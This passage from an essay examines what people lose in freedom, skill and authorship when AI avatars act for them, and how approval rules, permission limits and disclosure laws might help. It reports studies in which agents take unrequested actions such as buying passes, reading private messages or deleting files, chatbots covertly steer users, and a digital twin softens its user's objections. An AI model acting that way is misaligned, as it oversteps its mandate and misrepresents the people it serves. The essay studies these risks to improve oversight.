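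American colonists had a similar complaint in the 1760s, when the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act but declared that it could impose such taxes whenever it wished. A provider would be in much the same position as Parliament if it dropped a plan for sponsored purchases but its terms of service still allowed it to introduce them. Ruth accepted those terms, but Pettit denies that signing a contract makes everything done under it acceptable.

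How far a provider dominates Ruth depends on what she has handed over and what the company would lose by treating her badly. The company can raise the price, replace the model or close her account. Any of these would be a nuisance if the avatar only books her dental appointments, but if it handles her rent, her rota and her letters to her family, losing it would disrupt all of them at once. She could limit the company's power by threatening to leave, but only if she could take what the avatar has learned about her to a rival. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) predicts that this accumulated knowledge will make a general-purpose agent harder to leave than a website.

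People can also change their behaviour because of a power that nobody uses. Pettit's rough test of freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. If Ruth avoids criticising the company publicly in case it closes her account, the company has affected what she says without doing anything.

Some philosophers reply that people are free as long as nobody actually interferes with them, so Ruth loses no freedom while her provider behaves well. Others worry that the idea of domination covers too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains that if the mere ability to interfere were enough, any group of strangers who could gang up on someone would dominate her, and nobody could ever be free. One answer is that most strangers aren't organised to act together, whereas a company is. Ruth can also depend on a company without being dominated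 by it. She depends on her electricity supplier, but if the law limits when it can cut her off, it can't do so at will.

The objection that unused power is harmless is weaker for avatar providers than for the Roman master. The slave would know if his master gave him an order, but most of the people whom Salvi and colleagues' chatbots steered didn't notice. Ruth therefore couldn't be confident that her provider was leaving her alone. So even someone who cares only about actual interference has a reason to want checks on the provider's power.

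### Platforms already have this power

Such companies had power over Ruth before she got an avatar. Kapoor and colleagues describe how platforms track people, decide what they see and enforce rules that users had no part in making. Google handled close to 90% of online searches, and Meta owned three of the four largest social media services. An avatar from another company could weaken their power over her, for instance by collecting her friends' posts from several sites.

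An avatar could also weaken other people's power over Ruth. *The Coasean Singularity?* notes that some firms profit from customers who choose phone contracts that don't suit their usage, and an agent that calculated the costs would make this harder. If an avatar could quickly find Ruth another job or flat, her manager and landlord would have more reason to treat her well. Hamilton discusses a related argument that software can reduce domination by giving officials less room to act on moods and prejudice, provided that people can challenge its decisions.

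Whose interests an agent serves depends largely on who controls it. *The Coasean Singularity?* distinguishes a "bring-your-own" agent, which works for its user across many sites, from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends to its customers as a bowling alley lends shoes. A bowling-shoe agent is convenient and works well with the platform's systems, but may steer customers towards what the platform wants to sell. Kapoor and colleagues want people to have "agent advocates" that serve only them and run on their own devices or in a private, encrypted part of the cloud. If Ruth and her landlord each had one, they could deal with each other without relying on a company that profits from both.

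Kapoor and colleagues accept that this may not work. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an agent is loyal, and a company that starts by building advocates could later give in to the same temptations as platforms. Earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed, and many people may prefer the convenience of a platform's agent. They reply that even a partial move towards user control would help. That is reasonable, though advocates would also need something like the right to delegate, or websites could shut them out.

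An avatar that Ruth controls may also be weaker. A model small enough to run on her own laptop would probably be less capable than the one her letting agency rents, and Zhu and colleagues warn about this mismatch between consumers and large merchants. But in their simulation a weak buyer paid only about 2% more, while the sponsored flights cost about twice as much as the alternative. These figures come from separate experiments with different models, so they are only a rough guide. They suggest that when Ruth is shopping among many sellers, she may do better with a weaker avatar that serves her interests. In a dispute with her one landlord, an avatar that served someone else's interests would have less to steer her towards, so she might want the stronger one.

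## Whether the losses could be prevented or reversed

Even a loyal avatar running on Ruth's own laptop could promise the ward manager that she would work Sunday nights without first asking her. A setting that made the avatar wait for her answer might have prevented that, but no setting lets her take part in what the avatar does in her place. Delegation therefore always involves a loss of participation, while the loss of authorship depends largely on how people arrange it. Competence is somewhere between the two, because Ruth can keep up a skill by practising it even if she usually delegates. Her influence depends partly on what other people do with their avatars, so she can't protect it alone.

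### The arithmetic of approval

The avatar could ask before it acts, which would protect Ruth's authorship if she read each request and thought about it. If the avatar took 200 actions a day and she spent 30 seconds on each, reviewing them would take 100 minutes. That may be much less time than doing everything herself, but few people who got an avatar to save effort would keep it up.

People seem to review much faster than that. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action spent about eight seconds on each and blocked 60% of the unrequested ones. At that speed, Ruth could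 review 200 actions in about 26 minutes, but she might let 40% of the unrequested ones through.

Some participants may have approved extra actions because they liked them, such as a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 88% allowed. But about a third also let the assistant read private messages, and a similar share let it permanently delete an old timesheet. Nothing real was at stake, so people might take more care with their own messages. They might also take less care over longer use than in an experiment of about 11 minutes. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that in 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking them.

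Ruth could save time by making some decisions in advance. Yan had another group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Participants chose "ask" 81% of the time, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. After statistical adjustment, their rate of blocking these actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who reviewed every action individually. Yet participants in every group reported a high degree of control, so Ruth's sense of being in charge would not reliably show whether she was.

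Another option is for Ruth to review only the riskiest 5% of actions. She would then have ten requests a day, which would take five minutes at 30 seconds each. She would probably read them more carefully than she would read 200, and they should include anything like signing a lease or making a large payment.

This works only if something can identify the risky actions. In a separate test, Yan had an AI model sort software tools by what they could do. The model failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. Suppose Ruth's avatar attempted 100 dangerous actions and a similar model chose which ones to show her. At that error rate, 14 would go ahead without her seeing them. If she approved 40% of the rest, as Yan's participants did, about 34 more would go ahead, for a total of 48. This estimate is rough because it combines rates from two different tests.

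Reviewing only the riskiest actions also misses small ones that add up. In *Cognitive Digital Twins*, Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026) imagine a designer called Maya whose twin answers her messages and attends minor meetings. It agrees to deadlines she would have questioned and softens objections she would have stated directly. Probably none of these messages would rank among the riskiest 5%, but after a year Maya's colleagues would have a false idea of what she thinks of their work. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For example, agreeing to one extra Sunday looks harmless unless Ruth knows that the avatar has already agreed to five.

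To catch this, Ruth could also check five of the other 190 actions at random, which would take another two and a half minutes. If the avatar softened one message in ten, she would have about a 41% chance of seeing an example each day and a 93% chance over five days. But she might not see a problem in a single polite reply, so she would also need a regular list of everything the avatar had agreed to.

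Experienced users may find other ways to supervise. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) discusses evidence from Anthropic that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. That is encouraging for someone who watches an agent work, but Ruth can't interrupt a meeting she isn't following. She could correct the avatar afterwards, though few Habermolt users ever made such corrections.

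*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests should show whether an action can be undone. Ruth could then let the avatar book a refundable train ticket and save her attention for things she can't take back, such as her apology, even though it costs nothing to send.

### Limits on what an avatar may do

A stricter approach is to stop avatars from making promises. *From Role to Person* (Andersson and Elmqvist, 2026) describes "twin agents" that represent an absent colleague's knowledge and views at work but never impersonate her or commit her to anything. Ruth's twin could tell the ward manager that she has covered Sundays before and worries about tired staff, but the manager would have to wait for Ruth's answer. Because the twin can't make promises, any promise would be Ruth's own, even if she is too busy to review what the twin says.

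The manager might still get the wrong idea of what Ruth thinks. If the twin's account of her views surprises him, the twin may have a poor model of her or have made something up, or he may not know her as well as he thought. Andersson and Elmqvist argue that he can't tell which from the outside. They suggest that the twin separate what Ruth has said from what it has inferred, and cite the document it relies on. Their argument comes from designing such a system, and they haven't yet tested it with real colleagues.

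The limit also removes some of the benefits of delegation. Ruth's avatar couldn't settle the trumpet bargain without her, and someone who struggles to act unaided might need an avatar that can make commitments. Ruth might also get the worse nurses if Daniel's avatar could agree to a division immediately and hers couldn't. The limit would then protect her authorship but reduce her influence, unless the hospital imposed it on everyone.

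Bonagiri and colleagues would allow twins to make some commitments, but only with separate permission. Maya could let hers draft messages but not send them, or attend meetings but not agree to deadlines. She could later withdraw any permission, correct what the twin had learned about her, and retire it when it was out of date. Retiring it would help someone who has changed her mind, as Ruth did about Sundays. High-stakes actions would need confirmation, and a log would record who had approved what.

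These controls would give Maya more authorship, but they may be hard to implement. European data protection law already gives people rights to see, correct and delete their personal data, but Bonagiri and colleagues point out that a twin's belief about a person may be spread through a model rather than stored in a record the person can edit. If Maya's twin wrongly believes that she prefers a conciliatory tone, there might be no entry for her to correct.

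Even well-chosen limits can go out of date. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of 448 software developers, found that how much AI autonomy they accepted depended on how they related to their work, and could shift as AI improved. It describes fixed lists of forbidden tasks as brittle for this reason, and warns that the default settings of each new release may otherwise determine the limits. If an update switched Ruth's avatar from drafting family letters to sending them, she might not know until her brother mentioned receiving one.

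### Protecting skill and judgment

Limits on promises do little for Ruth's competence if the avatar still does all the thinking. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) recommend giving people and AI separate tasks instead of leaving people to correct the AI's work. They cite a breast cancer screening study in which a radiologist and an AI system read the scans independently, and patients had further tests if either flagged a scan. This arrangement found more cancers than the usual pair of radiologists, and the radiologist still got full practice reading scans.

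Ruth could do something similar with the council's housing plan by reading it and writing down her view before she sees the avatar's. This would exercise her judgment and show her whether the avatar's briefing had changed her mind. But it would use up the time the avatar was supposed to save, so she could do it only for the decisions she cared about most.

Buijsman and colleagues also want systems to warn users when a case is unlike those the AI learned from. For example, Ruth's avatar might tell her that it had never seen her apologise. They also suggest adding friction, such as a pause that makes the user think about what she values. They expect these measures to help but acknowledge that evidence is still lacking. In *Self++*, Piumsomboon (2026) proposes reducing help as the user's skill grows, which would also protect competence. A company that earns more when people use its avatar more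 would have little reason to build one like that.

Regular practice, such as negotiating her own rent every second year, would protect Ruth's participation as well as her competence. Pilots and doctors already have to keep their skills up to date, but Buijsman and colleagues knew of no evidence on whether such practice helps people cope with AI whose failures are hard to see. Practicing would also require Ruth to accept a worse lease sometimes, if the avatar was the better negotiator.

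Practice may not help if the avatar has changed what Ruth wants. Buijsman and colleagues think lost competence is easier to restore than altered values, partly because people are more likely to notice the loss. They discuss an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which participants wrote about social media with an AI assistant biased towards one side. Their opinions moved towards that side, but only 10% of those who already agreed with it noticed the bias, compared with 30% of those who didn't. Ruth's opinion about the car park could have changed in the same way.

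### Disclosure and the right to a human being

Some safeguards protect the people who deal with avatars. If an AI system interacts directly with people, the European Union's AI Act requires its provider to design it so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) lists agents and avatars among the systems covered. Most of the Act's rules apply from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission (2026).

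If Ruth's brother lived in Dublin, an avatar that wrote to him by itself would probably have to tell him it was an AI. But another law firm, Stephenson Harwood, notes that this duty applies only to direct interaction. If the avatar wrote a letter and Ruth sent it without reading it, the letter might not need a notice, although her brother would learn just as little from it about what she felt.

Disclosure makes him less likely to mistake the avatar's words for Ruth's, but it doesn't make them any more her own. Users also have a reason to avoid disclosure, since it makes their messages count for less. Bonagiri and colleagues propose labels that distinguish what a twin sent by itself from what a person approved. These labels are more informative, but "approved by Ruth" means little if she spent eight seconds reviewing the message.

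Bonagiri and colleagues also propose a "refusal floor", which would let people decline to use a twin without losing access to work, education, care or public services. People would also have to be able to reach a human when their rights or opportunities were at stake. These rules would protect Ruth's participation by letting her attend her own meetings and speak to a person at the council.

Whether they would protect her influence depends on what counts as a penalty. The hospital could keep employing Ruth when she attended in person and still let Daniel's avatar take the best nurses. To prevent that, it would also need a rule for sharing out nurses. Likewise, the person she reached at the letting agency would be of little use if he could only read out its avatar's decision. He would need the power to change it, and employing someone with that power would cost the agency more than employing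 a receptionist.

A right to deal with a human being can also conflict with the right to send an avatar. If Daniel may send his avatar, Ruth can't insist on meeting him. The law could avoid this conflict by placing the duty on institutions. The hospital would then have to provide a person for Ruth to talk to, though not necessarily Daniel. But this wouldn't bring back the two planners' weekly conversations.

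### Going back

If these safeguards failed, people might decide to return to acting in person. The United States Navy similarly returned to teaching navigation by the stars. It had gradually stopped teaching the skill after satellite navigation arrived, and all such training in the fleet had ended by 2006, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015). The head of Navy training told Michigan Public in *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers* (2016) that officers had needed the time to learn a complex electronic system.

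The Navy then began to worry that an enemy could jam or hack its satellite navigation. It resumed training for ships' navigators in 2011, and the Naval Academy began teaching the subject again in 2015. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015) reports that the Chief of Naval Operations gave the order and made the subject a lasting requirement for officers.

The Navy was fortunate that others had kept the skill alive. The Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, and one of its instructors shared his materials. A retired captain had set up a foundation to preserve the skill. It once had more than 500 navigators, but it closed in 2002 because, he said, the old navigators had all died.

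The revival was also modest. The Academy's course included three hours on celestial navigation, and an article from the U.S. Naval Institute complained that most sextants on Coast Guard ships got more attention during annual inventories than on watch. The Navy had restored a backup skill, but its ships still relied on satellites.

Dependence on calculators has never been reversed, and hardly anyone wants to reverse it. Buijsman and colleagues explain that a decline in mental arithmetic rarely matters once people have learned to handle numbers, because calculators are very reliable and their serious errors are easy to spot. Children also still learn to add and multiply before they rely on calculators. Avatars lack most of these advantages. An adult who lets an avatar handle her disputes may never see its mistakes, and a child who has always had one would have no earlier skill to recover.

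To bargain in person again, Ruth would also need someone at the letting agency to bargain with, whereas the stars were still there when the Navy's officers went back to their sextants. After ten years of dealing with avatars, the agency might have closed its office and dismissed the staff who knew how to negotiate. Reopening the office for one tenant would make no sense, and other tenants would have little reason to give up their avatars until it reopened. Keeping some of these arrangements going, as the Merchant Marine Academy did with its course, would probably be easier than rebuilding them later. The hospital, for instance, could hold one rota meeting a month with no avatars present.
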